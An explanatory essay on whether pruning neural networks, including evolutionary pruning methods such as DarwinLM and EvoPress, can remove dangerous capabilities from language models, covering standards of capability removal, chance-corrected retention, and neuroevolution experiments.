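# Shrinking neural networks as a way to limit dangerous AI capabilities

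## The question, and what counts as removing a capability

Pruning a neural network means removing parts of it after training to make it cheaper to store and run. Engineers have done this since the late 1980s, and many now prune large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The results are good enough to suggest that pruning might also limit a model's dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Whether pruning can do this depends partly on experimental results and partly on what counts as removing a capability.

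### Parameters, pruning and search

A neural network represents its input (for a language model, the text so far) as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers and adds up the results. The stored numbers are called parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) studies language models with one to two billion parameters, which run on phones and laptops. The largest open models have a trillion or more.

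Pruning deletes some of a network's weights or sets them to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 50 per cent sparsity has lost half its weights. According to O'Neill's *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020), the most common rule is to remove the weights closest to zero. More careful rules estimate how much the network's error would grow without a given weight, and remove the weights that would increase it least. These estimates usually require running some examples, called calibration data, through the network.

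Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. The tables of weights stay the same size, so the network typically needs special hardware or software to run any faster, as *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) points out. Structured pruning removes whole units, either entire layers or the neurons and attention heads inside them (an attention head is a component that relates one part of a text to another). This leaves an ordinary network with fewer parameters. Both kinds of pruning can do damage, and engineers commonly repair some of it by training the network further. They call this recovery training, though Dhoka and some others call it healing.

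Some layers can lose more than others, and there are far too many ways to divide the cuts among them to try them all. Evolutionary search starts from one candidate, the parent, and makes copies with small random changes. It gives each copy a score, called its fitness, then keeps the best and repeats the process. In *DarwinLM* (Tang, Sieberling and colleagues, 2025), each change moves some sparsity from one part of the network to another, and a copy is fitter the more closely its outputs match the original model's on a small calibration set. This score doesn't measure dangerous abilities, so any damage the search does to them is accidental.

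### The argument in premises

The case for shrinking as a safety measure runs like this:

1. Networks can shrink at little cost to their performance.
2. Smaller networks can do less than larger ones.
3. So shrinking is a cheap way to limit what a network can do that is dangerous.

Evidence supports both premises. Tang and colleagues cut Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to half its size and recovered over 90 per cent of its accuracy on standard tests. On the second premise, O'Neill writes that larger networks have generally performed better, up to GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters allowed it to translate and do simple arithmetic after seeing only a few examples.

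The two premises are hard to combine, because the first is true to the extent that a model keeps its abilities when it is shrunk, while the conclusion requires it to lose some of them. A model that keeps nine tenths of its accuracy has presumably also kept much of whatever made it dangerous. Finding a flaw in someone else's software, for example, draws on the same reading and programming skills that ordinary tests measure.

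The word "smaller" also means different things in the two premises. The first concerns large networks cut down after training, while the evidence for the second comes from networks trained at different sizes. O'Neill reports a 2017 comparison by Zhu and Gupta in which large, heavily pruned networks consistently beat small dense ones, even though pruning had removed up to 90% of their non-zero parameters, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Zhu and Gupta worked with image networks and an older type of language network, so the numbers may not carry over to current models. But O'Neill's explanation is general. Extra parameters widen the range of solutions that training can find, and a good solution, once found, may fit into fewer parameters. A pruned network can therefore be more capable than its parameter count suggests.

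A network can keep 90 per cent of its performance on average and still lose one ability completely, and Dhoka and colleagues found that pruning damages some abilities far more than others. If dangerous abilities were among the first to go and did not return, shrinking could make a network safer with little loss of overall performance. The argument would then need this as an additional premise, which neither of the original two supports.

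*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an inability safety case, a structured argument, based on tests for dangerous capabilities, that a system cannot cause a given harm because it lacks the ability. A developer who can make that argument does not need special precautions against misuse, such as monitoring or vetting users. A mistaken claim of inability is therefore worse than no claim, because the developer may drop other defences after relying on it.

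### Three proposals

People who hope smaller networks will be safer may have any of three measures in mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The bluntest approach is a size ceiling, a rule that forbids models above a given number of parameters. Its defenders would have to show that the dangerous ability requires more parameters than the rule allows, and will still require them as training methods improve. They would also have to address the possibility that a developer could train a network above the limit, prune it and release it as a small one, with the advantage over other small networks that Zhu and Gupta measured. If the ceiling applied only at release, developers would have an incentive to do this.

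Another proposal is to shrink a general model until it can do only one task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) reason that a coding assistant holds a lot of knowledge it never uses for coding, and that a narrower system might have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to understand and verify. This works only if the wanted and unwanted skills are in parts of the network that can be separated, and Michaud and colleagues found that often they are not. The task itself must also be harmless, because a model that can only program may still have most of the capabilities a hacker wants.

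The most precise option is to prune only the weights behind one ability and leave the model otherwise general. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters to zero, which made it much less able to comply with harmful requests. In a model of eight billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, so the network is practically as large as before. Anyone proposing this as a safeguard has to show that the removed weights carried the ability itself and not just the means of expressing it. But training on a few harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, and Orgad and colleagues conclude that the underlying knowledge had survived.

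The last two proposals are easy to confuse because both may use the same pruning tools. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a catalogue of what developers can do about a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, lists them separately. It classes removing a dangerous capability as a restriction on capabilities and "narrowing" a model as a restriction on uses. Narrowing is meant to remove every ability the developer hasn't chosen to keep, including dangerous ones that nobody has foreseen, whereas pruning a single ability leaves those unforeseen dangers in place.

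### Three standards of removal

Each proposal concludes that a model cannot do something, and that claim can be weak or strong. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model that reports which attributes are present in an input is trained to stop reporting attribute B. The output for B becomes small, but B may be gone from the model or a small change may be able to bring it back.

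By the weakest standard, an ability is gone if the model fails or refuses when a tester asks for it in the ordinary way, even if the knowledge is still in its parameters. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making language models lose chosen knowledge, calls this behavioural suppression and places most methods that adjust the weights with further training at this level.

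A stronger standard is that prompting and sampling cannot bring out the ability. The tester leaves the weights alone and varies everything else, including the wording, the examples in the prompt and the number of attempts. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. A common default, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely fragment, while sampling sometimes draws one of the others. An answer that pruning has pushed from first place to third will never appear under greedy decoding, but it may turn up within a few samples. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found many of the lost answers of pruned models in this position. Such an ability is latent, meaning that it doesn't appear by default but can still be brought out by prompting or sampling.

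Testing against this standard has no natural stopping point. Shah and colleagues use "elicitation" to mean trying to find out everything a model can do, including by briefly retraining it. They concede that there will always be another way to raise a model's score, and they leave open how much effort is enough. Passing therefore shows only that the attempts actually made did not elicit the capability.

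The strongest of the three standards allows the tester to change the weights. By this standard, an ability is gone if restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Shah and colleagues treat this as the gold standard. A relearning test trains the model on the removed material and compares how fast the ability returns with how fast it is learned by a network trained without any of that material, which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call an oracle in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In one of their experiments, which aimed to remove Korean, the original model was trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle with the same architecture was trained only on the English. Lee and colleagues then trained the original to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical. It still relearned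 Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, which shows that a model can behave almost exactly like one that never had an ability and still fail the relearning test.

This standard is relative, so if a capable model can learn a dangerous skill from a short course of training, a removal could meet the standard perfectly and still delay the skill's return very little. Heavy pruning may also slow all of a network's learning, so slow relearning of one ability is weak evidence of removal unless the network learns other new material at a normal pace.

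*Position* (2026), a paper about overuse of the term "machine unlearning", reserves it for models that match, at least approximately, one retrained without the data in question. Such a model must also lose any useful ability it owed to those data. This standard makes sense for complying with a demand to delete somebody's data, but it is stricter than safety requires, because the concern there is what the model can do, regardless of how it learned to do it.

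How strict the standard should be depends on who can access the weights. If a company keeps its model behind an interface, most users can only prompt it, so the middle standard is enough for them as long as nobody steals the weights and the company does not sell retraining as a service. Once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware and skill can retrain the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a developer cannot take back an open release, and that one altered copy can spread to a large number of users. Only one person then has to retrain the model to restore the ability, and everyone who downloads that copy gets it too. For open models, only the strongest standard offers much protection, and even that protection is limited by how hard it is to teach the ability from scratch.

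### Measuring what is left

Most studies of pruning report retention, the share of its original score that a model keeps on a given test:

retention = pruned score / original score

On multiple-choice tests this flatters the pruned model, because guessing earns points. The remedy is to subtract the score that guessing would earn from both models:

chance-corrected retention = (pruned score − chance) / (original score − chance)

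Suppose a model answers 65 per cent of the questions on a four-option test correctly before pruning and 35 per cent after. Its plain retention is 35/65, or 0.54. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and subtracting that from both scores gives a corrected retention of (35 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 0.25. The model has therefore lost three quarters of its above-chance score, although plain retention suggests a loss of a little under half. Even if the pruned model answered at random, its plain retention would be 0.38.

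The correction can reverse a conclusion. When Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the sixteen layers of a small Llama model, it retained 0.76 of its score on a test of general knowledge. The corrected figure was −0.05, which means the model did no better than guessing. They treat this result as fragile because the intact model scored only seven percentage points above chance, a denominator so small that a few questions can change the ratio substantially.

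Both formulas measure only the behaviour that a particular test elicits. A corrected retention of zero on a test of weapons knowledge would meet the weakest standard of removal, but would not show whether the other two were met. The result also depends on the test's format. Wen and colleagues gave pruned models the same questions in two formats, and the models often picked the right answer from a list when they could not produce it unaided. When the model has to write out its answer, guessing adds almost nothing to the score, so the two formulas give nearly the same number.

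## How evolutionary search produces small networks

Researchers used evolutionary search to build neural networks long before they used it to prune language models. In this older field, called neuroevolution, they set a network's weights, and often its layout, by mutation and selection. The method suits tasks such as steering a robot, where a designer can score the overall result but cannot supply the correct output for every moment. Small networks are attractive here because the search must find a good value for every weight. Experiments in neuroevolution are the closest precedent for the idea that pressure towards a smaller network might remove abilities its task does not require.

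### Three ways for size to enter a search

The most direct way is to make size part of the fitness score:

fitness = task score + f × sparsity

The designer chooses f, which sets how much task performance the search will give up for a smaller network. A very small f makes sparsity only a tiebreaker between networks that do the task equally well, while a very large f may lead the search to select a network that has almost no connections and cannot do the task at all.

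Size can also change as a side effect of mutation, even if the fitness score ignores it. Suppose that in each generation every existing connection has a probability p_disconnect of disappearing, and every missing connection has a probability p_connect of returning. If no connection mattered to fitness, losses and gains would balance when the share of connections present reached

p_connect / (p_connect + p_disconnect)

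If mutations are equally likely to add or remove a connection, a fully connected network would lose about half its connections by chance alone. Selection changes this outcome because networks that lose a connection they need leave fewer descendants.

The remaining option is a fixed limit on network size, which was built into some early systems. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) describes one that stored every network as a string of bits of the same length. Its user had to choose the maximum number of neurons in advance and repeat the experiment if that proved too few. With a preset pruning rate, which is also a fixed limit, fitness affects which parts are removed but not how many. DarwinLM works this way, since its mutations keep total sparsity at the level the user set.

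### Why evolved networks tend to grow

Without a size limit or a penalty for size, evolved networks often grow much larger with very little improvement. Researchers call this bloat. *Efficient Neural Network Pruning during Neuro-Evolution* (Siebel, Bötel and Sommer) cites a textbook that calls it "survival of the fattest".

Stanley and Miikkulainen argue that evolutionary search can produce needlessly large networks when it starts from random layouts, which contain many untested neurons and connections. If the fitness score does not penalize size, a large network that scores well will spread whether or not it needs all its parts. A size penalty could address this, but they wanted to avoid "a specially contrived fitness function". Their method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), starts from minimal networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. A new part usually lowers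 a network's score until its weights have had a few generations to adjust. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species whose members share their fitness, which gives a new design time to improve before it competes with the whole population. On a pole-balancing task, NEAT was five times faster than a leading method with a fixed layout.

NEAT starts with small networks, but its original mutations can add parts and not remove them, so a connection that helped early on stays even after it becomes redundant. Green's *Phased Searching with NEAT* proposed alternating between phases that only add structure and phases that only remove it.

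*Biologically-Inspired Homeostasis for Neuroevolution* (Singh, Lyu and Desell, 2026) tested a schedule of this kind on EXAMM, a newer system similar to NEAT that evolves networks for predicting time series. EXAMM ordinarily picks at random among eleven mutations. Singh and colleagues classify seven as enlarging a network, three as shrinking it and one as copying it, so the mutations probably push networks towards growth even before selection does. The new version alternates between growth phases, which exclude the shrinking mutations, and pruning phases, which exclude the enlarging ones. Singh and colleagues tried nine schedules, with phases lasting for 50, 100 or 200 new networks, and ran each schedule ten times on each of two tasks, predicting an aircraft's pitch from flight recorder data and predicting a wind turbine's power output from its sensors.

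None of the schedules changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The one with the most pruning, 50 networks of growth followed by 200 of pruning, cut the average wind turbine network from 103.1 weights to 79.0 and the average flight network from 75.7 to 67.9. Most of the other schedules had no reliable effect on size, and on each task only two of the nine produced significantly smaller networks than ordinary EXAMM. One schedule raised the average flight network to 85.5 weights, but runs varied so much that this may be chance. Every schedule that significantly reduced network size had a pruning phase at least twice as long as its growth phase.

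EANT2, a system developed by Siebel and colleagues, adds and deletes parts of a network at random and keeps the smaller network when fitness stays the same. Its networks gradually shrank over long runs, so they must have contained many redundant connections, but removing them this way took a lot of computing time. Siebel and colleagues therefore began calculating which connections to remove instead of deleting them at random.

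EANT2 tunes a network's weights by sampling many slightly different settings, and it estimates which combinations of weight changes barely affect the score. Once the tuning has settled, the pruning step looks for a weight that it can bring to zero by making a small change of this kind, shifting the other weights to compensate. It then tests the network and keeps the cut only if the error has risen by less than 0.1 per cent.

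Siebel and colleagues evolved networks to steer a robot arm using measurements from images, in five runs with pruning and five without. After fifteen generations, the average size was 59.8 with pruning and 73.6 without, a reduction of 19 per cent. Fitness was almost the same (−0.2277 with pruning against −0.2267 without, where zero would be perfect). Cuts are accepted based only on the arm's error, so pruning can remove any connection the arm does not need, whatever else that connection might do.

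### Agents in mazes

Gerum, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsity Through Evolutionary Pruning Prevents Neuronal Networks from Overfitting*, tried both a size term in the fitness score and mutations that cut connections. Each network had 16 neurons and controlled an agent in a maze 400 cells long and 22 wide, with walls jutting in from the top and bottom every few cells. Seven neurons received the inputs. Three of these held the distance to the nearest wall ahead, to the left and to the right, up to ten cells, and the other four served as a compass. Another three neurons stood for going straight, turning left and turning right, and the agent took the action whose neuron had the highest value. The remaining six neurons were available for intermediate steps.

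The search began with 1,000 agents with random weights. Each generation then went as follows:

1. Every agent took 400 actions in each of ten training mazes and received a fitness score at the end.
2. Offspring of the better half replaced the worse half. Agents with higher scores had more offspring on average, but a cap on each agent's chance of becoming a parent preserved some variety.
3. Mutation added a small random number to each weight.
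4. In some versions of the experiment, mutation also cut each existing connection with a probability of 1 per cent and restored each missing one with the same probability. A cut connection stayed at zero until another mutation restored it.

The fitness score had three parts:

fitness = distance score − highest average activation + f × sparsity

distance score = (average of √distance over the ten mazes)²

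The square roots favour agents that perform consistently across mazes. An agent that covers 100 cells in every maze has a distance score of 100. One that covers 200 cells in five mazes and none in the other five has the same average distance but a score of only 50. The activation term penalises networks whose neurons run at high values. The reward for sparsity was optional, with f set to 0.1 in two versions of the experiment and zero in the rest. Even at 0.1, a network could gain at most 0.1 points by losing connections, which is equivalent to a tenth of a cell if the formula counts distance in cells, as it appears to.

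The search settled after about 5,000 generations, and Gerum and colleagues ran each version with five random seeds. The best agents in the ten training mazes came from the versions with little or no pressure towards sparsity. Agents that evolved with the 1 per cent cutting rate did slightly worse there, but better in mazes they had never seen. The denser networks had overfitted, meaning part of what they had learned applied only to the training mazes.

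Most of the pressure toward small networks seems to have come from the cutting mutations. Gerum and colleagues counted the version with only a sparsity reward and a version with a cutting rate of 0.1 per cent among those with low pressure, which overfitted. But the agents failed to improve steadily when the search could only cut and restore connections, without mutating the weights. Results were best when the probability of cutting a connection was equal to or somewhat higher than the probability of restoring one.

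Some useless parts still remained. Random cutting can leave groups of neurons that are connected to one another but no longer influence the agent's actions. These groups reduce the agent's fitness little or not at all, so there is little selection pressure to remove them. Gerum and colleagues recommend deleting them separately at the end.

The task was also very simple. Networks of 11 neurons could not solve it, and adding neurons beyond 16 did not improve performance. An agent with a compass can choose each move from what it senses at that moment, without memory. The best networks passed signals straight from inputs to outputs, and Gerum and colleagues acknowledge that the mazes were too easy to require anything more complex.

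### Soft robots

In *Merging pruning and neuroevolution*, Nadizar, Medvet and colleagues (2022) used a fixed limit instead. They simulated flat robots made of ten soft squares, which move by expanding and contracting. In some designs one network controlled the whole body, and in others each square had its own. The designs had between 117 and 4,121 weights to evolve.

Each robot travelled over randomly generated hills for 60 seconds. After 20 seconds the simulator cut 12.5, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the robot's connections, and the robot's average speed over the remaining 40 seconds was its fitness. Depending on the run, the simulator cut the connections with the smallest weights, those that had carried the weakest signals so far, or a random selection. Each population of 48 robots evolved for 416 generations. The main experiment repeated every combination of design, rule and pruning rate ten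 times, for a total of 1,170 runs.

Random pruning seriously harmed the robots' performance. Robots pruned by weight or by signal were much faster than those pruned at random, although speed generally fell as the pruning rate rose. Nadizar and colleagues describe the results of these two rules as comparable to those without pruning, but their statistics are less favourable. In a set of 72 comparisons covering two body shapes, pruned and unpruned robots differed significantly in 42. Only 24 of the 72 involved random pruning, so at least 18 of the 48 comparisons for the other two rules showed a significant difference.

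Evolving under pruning made the robots more tolerant of it. At almost every pruning rate, they were faster than robots that had evolved with all their connections and lost some afterwards. A few moved properly only after pruning. On 17 new terrains, including steps and slopes, robots pruned by weight or signal did about as well as unpruned ones. Only the simplest design with a single network seemed to gain from pruning, so the improvement that Gerum and colleagues found in unseen mazes may not be general.

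Nadizar and colleagues point out that random pruning also had opposite effects in the two studies, helping the maze agents and harming the robots. Inheritance probably explains much of the difference. A maze agent passed its cuts on to its offspring, so a helpful cut could spread through the population. A robot's offspring inherited the weights from before pruning and then lost a new random selection of connections, up to three quarters of them at once, so a helpful cut in one generation did not benefit the next. The inherited network therefore never became smaller, whichever rule the simulator used.

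Carefully choosing which connections to remove is not always better than removing them at random. In *Guiding Evolutionary AutoEncoder Training with Activation-Based Pruning Operators*, Jorgensen, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) pruned autoencoders, which are pairs of networks in which one compresses data and the other reconstructs it. When they trained a single pair, a rule based on the neurons' activity worked better than random pruning. When they evolved populations of compressing and reconstructing networks together, random pruning worked better. The cuts were not permanent, because training continued after each one and could make a removed weight nonzero again.

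### Neurons as competing populations

Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, apply the idea of selection inside a single network. They train it in the ordinary way but treat each interior neuron as a population that can grow or die out. A number called the neuron's mass, initially 1, multiplies its contribution to the network. In the basic version, mass changes at every step by

change in mass = rate × mass × (fitness − average fitness)

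A neuron's fitness is high if changing its mass would strongly affect the network's error, and a small penalty discourages large masses. The masses of neurons with below-average fitness should therefore shrink towards zero, at which point removing those neurons would not harm the network.

Shah and Khan tested this on images of handwritten digits, using a network with 768 interior neurons. Every neuron's mass stayed above 0.6, so none came close to dying out, and a rule that removed only neurons that had died out would have removed none. Shah and Khan instead ranked the neurons by mass after training and removed a chosen share of them, starting with the lowest. Accuracy on the test images fell from 98.08 per cent with the full network to about 95.5 per cent with 35 per cent of the neurons removed, and to between 88.3 and 88.6 per cent with half removed. Removing half the neurons thus raised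 the error rate about sixfold, from 1.9 per cent to about 11.5 per cent.

This is ordinary pruning after training, with a new way of ranking the neurons that may not be a good one. Shah and Khan report only one run per version, all with the same random seed. They did not compare their ranking with random removal or with the usual rule of removing small weights, and they did no recovery training.

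### One task per network

The results show that evolved networks often contain unnecessary connections, and that a search can remove many of them with little loss of performance. But every network in these experiments had a single task and no second ability, so the results cannot show that the search would also remove an unwanted ability.

The denser networks overfitted to ten particular mazes. Pressure towards sparsity prevented some of this, and the sparser networks were better at finding their way through mazes in general. Many dangerous capabilities are also general skills. Looking for flaws in unfamiliar software, for example, is more like crossing a new maze than remembering an old one. If the maze result carried over to such skills, pruning could make a network more dangerous.

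Suppose a network has two abilities, and the fitness score measures only one. Removing connections that serve only the other ability does not lower fitness, so a search under steady pressure to shrink should eventually cut them. The hope that the smallest network able to do a task will have no hidden aims rests on similar reasoning. However, connections that serve both abilities would stay, because cutting them would lower fitness. How much of the unmeasured ability survived would depend on how much the two had in common. The pressure to shrink would also have to be strong and thorough to remove the unneeded connections. Most of Singh and colleagues' schedules did not reliably shrink networks, and the maze experiment left idle groups of neurons behind.

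Researchers could test this directly by training a network on two tasks, evolving it towards a smaller size while scoring only one task, and then measuring its performance on the other. A relearning test would show whether the network had lost the second ability or only stopped showing it. This experiment would take little compute with small networks like the maze agents, but none of these studies tried it.

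An evolutionary search on a language model may not select against unwanted abilities. DarwinLM's fitness score rewards similarity to the original model, which favours keeping any ability that the calibration text exercises, including unwanted ones.

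## Evolutionary pruning of large language models

A language model has billions of weights, too many for an evolutionary search to mutate one by one. DarwinLM instead searches for a short list of numbers that sets how heavily to prune each part of the network. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, each with an attention block, made up of attention heads, and a feed-forward block, made up of neurons. A candidate is therefore a list of 64 pruning levels, each from 0 (keep the whole block) to 10 (remove it).

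### The objective

Tang and colleagues define the best candidate as the solution to

minimise KL(original, pruned), subject to size(pruned) ≤ target

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. At every point in a text, the original model gives each possible next token a probability P, and the pruned model gives it a probability Q. The divergence at that point is the sum, over all tokens, of

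P × log(P / Q)

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. It becomes large when the pruned model gives a very low probability to something the original would probably have written. DarwinLM averages the divergence over a small sample of calibration text, and a lower average means higher fitness.

The score comes from *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier search of the same kind. Running benchmarks on every candidate would take too long, so *EvoPress* measures only how far each candidate departs from the original model. Sieberling and colleagues found that about 64,000 tokens of text were enough to judge a candidate reliably.

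Sieberling and colleagues also showed why a search is useful. A simpler method would rate the importance of each block separately and remove the least important ones, but the effect of removing several blocks is not the sum of their separate effects. In one example, the intact Llama-3-8B had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, of 5.5 on Wikipedia articles. Removing one set of blocks raised its perplexity to 188, and removing further blocks lowered it to 24.

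### Pruning each block in advance

Before the search begins, DarwinLM prunes every block to every level and stores the results, so that it can assemble any candidate from ready-made parts. The pruning method comes from *ZipLM* (Kurtic, Frantar and Alistarh, 2023). It runs calibration text through the original model and records what enters each block's output matrix, the table of weights that carries the block's results to the rest of the network. If W is this matrix and X holds the recorded inputs, the outputs are WX. The aim is to find a pruned matrix Ŵ whose outputs on the same text are as close to these as possible:

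minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²

Each neuron corresponds to one column of W, and each attention head to a group of columns. If M is the set of columns to remove, the error this causes, after the best possible adjustment of the remaining weights, is

cost(M) = Σᵢ W(i,M) × (H⁻¹(M,M))⁻¹ × W(i,M)ᵀ, where H = XXᵀ

The sum runs over the rows of W. For a single neuron j the formula reduces to

cost(j) = (sum of the squared weights in column j) / H⁻¹(j,j)

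The numerator is larger for neurons with large weights, so removing them increases the error more. The denominator is large, and the increase in error therefore small, if the neuron is rarely active or if other neurons tend to be active at the same time and can compensate for its removal. H contains this information about neuron activity. Apart from a constant factor, H is also the matrix of second derivatives of the error, which is why engineers call the method second-order pruning.

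Suppose neurons A and B feed a single output with weights of 2 and 1. Both are equally active (H has 1s on its diagonal), and their activity is closely related (the other entries are 0.9). If their activity were unrelated, removing A would increase the output's squared error by 4, and removing B would increase it by 1. Because each neuron can largely replace the other, the formula gives increases of only 0.76 and 0.19. The algorithm removes B, which adds less error, and raises A's weight from 2 to 2.9 to compensate. Removing A as well would now add a further 8.41. The algorithm therefore recalculates the increases after every removal, since the original values would have made both neurons look expendable.

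This compensation matters for safety, because the algorithm transfers as much of a deleted neuron's work as it can to the neurons that remain.

Tang and colleagues calibrated this step on 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens each from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They removed attention heads one at a time and neurons in multiples of 32. Once a column of the output matrix is gone, the weights that computed its input have no effect, so DarwinLM generally deletes them too.

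### Mutation, brief training and selection

The search starts from a candidate with the same pruning level in every block. In each generation it makes 16 copies of the current parent and mutates them. Each mutation raises the pruning level of one block and lowers that of another block of the same type. The steps between levels are equal, so the total size stays fixed. Most copies differ from their parent in only a few blocks.

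DarwinLM trains the candidates briefly before comparing them, because the model that is best straight after pruning may not be the best after recovery training. In one case in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), programming models that had lost 10 or 15 per cent of their parameters did better after fine-tuning than one that had lost 5 per cent.

Selection takes four rounds. In the first, the parent and its 16 offspring each train on 10,000 tokens, and the eight with the lowest divergence from the original model survive. The later rounds use 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens and leave four, two and one. The winner passes on its list of pruning levels but not its training, so its offspring start again from the stored blocks. Over 200 generations, the search tests 3,200 offspring and uses roughly 270 million tokens of training. The finished model then trains on 10 billion more.

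### Results

Tang and colleagues compared DarwinLM with uniform pruning, which cuts every block by the same share. The table shows average percentage accuracy across eight tests for Llama-2-7B and nine for the other models.

| Model | Parameters before and after | Original | Uniform pruning | DarwinLM before final training | DarwinLM after 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.7 to 2.7 billion | 69.2 | 40.1 | 57.2 | 62.8 |
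| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 to 4.6 billion | 72.8 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 14 to 8.4 billion | 78.6 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 to 16 billion | 75.2 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 69.7 |

On the two Llama models, uniform pruning reduced the average score to near chance. The evolutionary search produced much higher scores, even though the uniformly pruned Llama-2-7B kept more parameters (3.4 billion) than the version found by the search. A random search on Llama-3.1-8B reached 46.7, so part of the gain came from trying many candidates and part from evolution. The search helped much less on the Qwen models.

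Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model therefore uses about three billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token. DarwinLM pruned neurons inside the experts but did not prune the attention blocks. Training on another 40 billion tokens raised the average test score from 69.7 to 70.8. On one test of school science questions, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original. Tang and colleagues used a proprietary dataset to train the pruned model, so it may have learned some things that the original did not know.

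The main competing method on Llama-2-7B is ShearedLlama, which Xia, Gao and colleagues introduced in *Sheared LLaMA* (2023). The method attaches an adjustable number, called a mask, to every layer, head and neuron, and trains the masks together with the weights until each mask settles near 0 (remove) or 1 (keep). Penalties force the pruned network into a shape the designer chose in advance, with the same number of heads and neurons in every layer. DarwinLM's networks are much less regular, and the one made from Llama-2-7B has several layers with no attention heads.

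ShearedLlama averaged 62.6 after 50 billion tokens of recovery training, and DarwinLM averaged 62.8 after 20 billion. Tang and colleagues present DarwinLM's result as needing a fifth of the training, but that counts only the 10 billion tokens after the final pruning. They pruned Llama-2-7B in two stages and trained the half-size model on another 10 billion tokens in between, so the 57.2 in the table, which they label "one-shot", already includes some recovery. When they retrained ShearedLlama on their own data, it reached 61.9 after 10 billion tokens and 63.0 after 30 billion. DarwinLM's advantage is therefore modest, and part of its lead over the published ShearedLlama probably comes from better training text.

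### How much is "little" performance loss?

Results for Llama-3.1-8B seem to support the premise that networks can shrink with little loss of performance. After recovery training, the 4.6-billion-parameter version had an average score of 63.7, or 87.5 per cent of the original's 72.8.

Guessing accounts for part of that. Three of the nine tests offer two possible answers, and the other six generally offer four, so guessing would give an average score of about 33 per cent. Correcting for guessing lowers retention to about 77 per cent.

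The average also hides large differences between tests. The original model scored only 31.1 per cent on LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles with four options, so there was little to lose there, and the pruned model scored 30.7. MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and also has four options, shows a much larger loss. The original scored 65.2 per cent. Pruning reduced this to 28.5, and recovery training raised it to 40.6. The corrected figures are

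after pruning: (28.5 − 25) / (65.2 − 25) = 0.09

after recovery training: (40.6 − 25) / (65.2 − 25) = 0.39

One model kept 87.5 per cent of its average score but lost about three fifths of its above-chance score on the broadest test of knowledge in the set. The larger models had smaller losses by the same calculation.

| Model | MMLU, original | After pruning | After 10 billion tokens | Chance-corrected retention |
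|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 80.0 | 43.1 | 57.9 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.6 | 55.1 | 66.9 | 0.77 |

Tang and colleagues left MMLU out of their main comparison for Llama-2-7B. Their appendix shows that halving the model reduced its score from 46.6 to 24.8, no better than guessing. Xia and colleagues report that ShearedLlama scored only 26.4 after 50 billion tokens of recovery training, a corrected retention of 0.06. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the model has to write out its answer, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 15.6 per cent to 3.4 with DarwinLM and 3.7 with ShearedLlama, even after recovery training.

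The search did not protect this knowledge especially well. On Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, uniform pruning scored 45.5 on MMLU, slightly above DarwinLM's 43.1 before recovery training, although DarwinLM had the better average. A candidate can closely match the original model on a sample of web text and still answer fewer exam questions correctly.

MMLU mostly measures ordinary academic knowledge, so losing three fifths of it is a considerable sacrifice for a developer, even if the loss also makes the model safer. If further training restores the knowledge, the sacrifice is smaller, but any dangerous knowledge lost along with it may return too.

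### Other searches

EvoPress does no recovery training. It can prune whole blocks or individual weights, or reduce the numerical precision of the weights. In one experiment, Sieberling and colleagues used unstructured pruning to set 70 per cent of the weights in Llama-3-8B to zero. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.6 per cent to 50.8 per cent with EvoPress and to 44.1 per cent with uniform pruning.

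Self-Pruner, from *Towards Efficient Automatic Self-Pruning of Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to carry out the evolutionary steps. The model is given a description of the network and proposes 30 lists of pruning rates. It is then given the lists with their fitness scores and proposes new ones, in up to 20 rounds. In the main experiments, GPT-4o proposed the pruning rates for Llama and Vicuna models, so the models did not prune themselves, despite the method's name. Replacing GPT-4o's first set of lists with random ones lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 60.8 to 59.3 per cent at a pruning rate of 30 per cent, so its initial suggestions helped a little.

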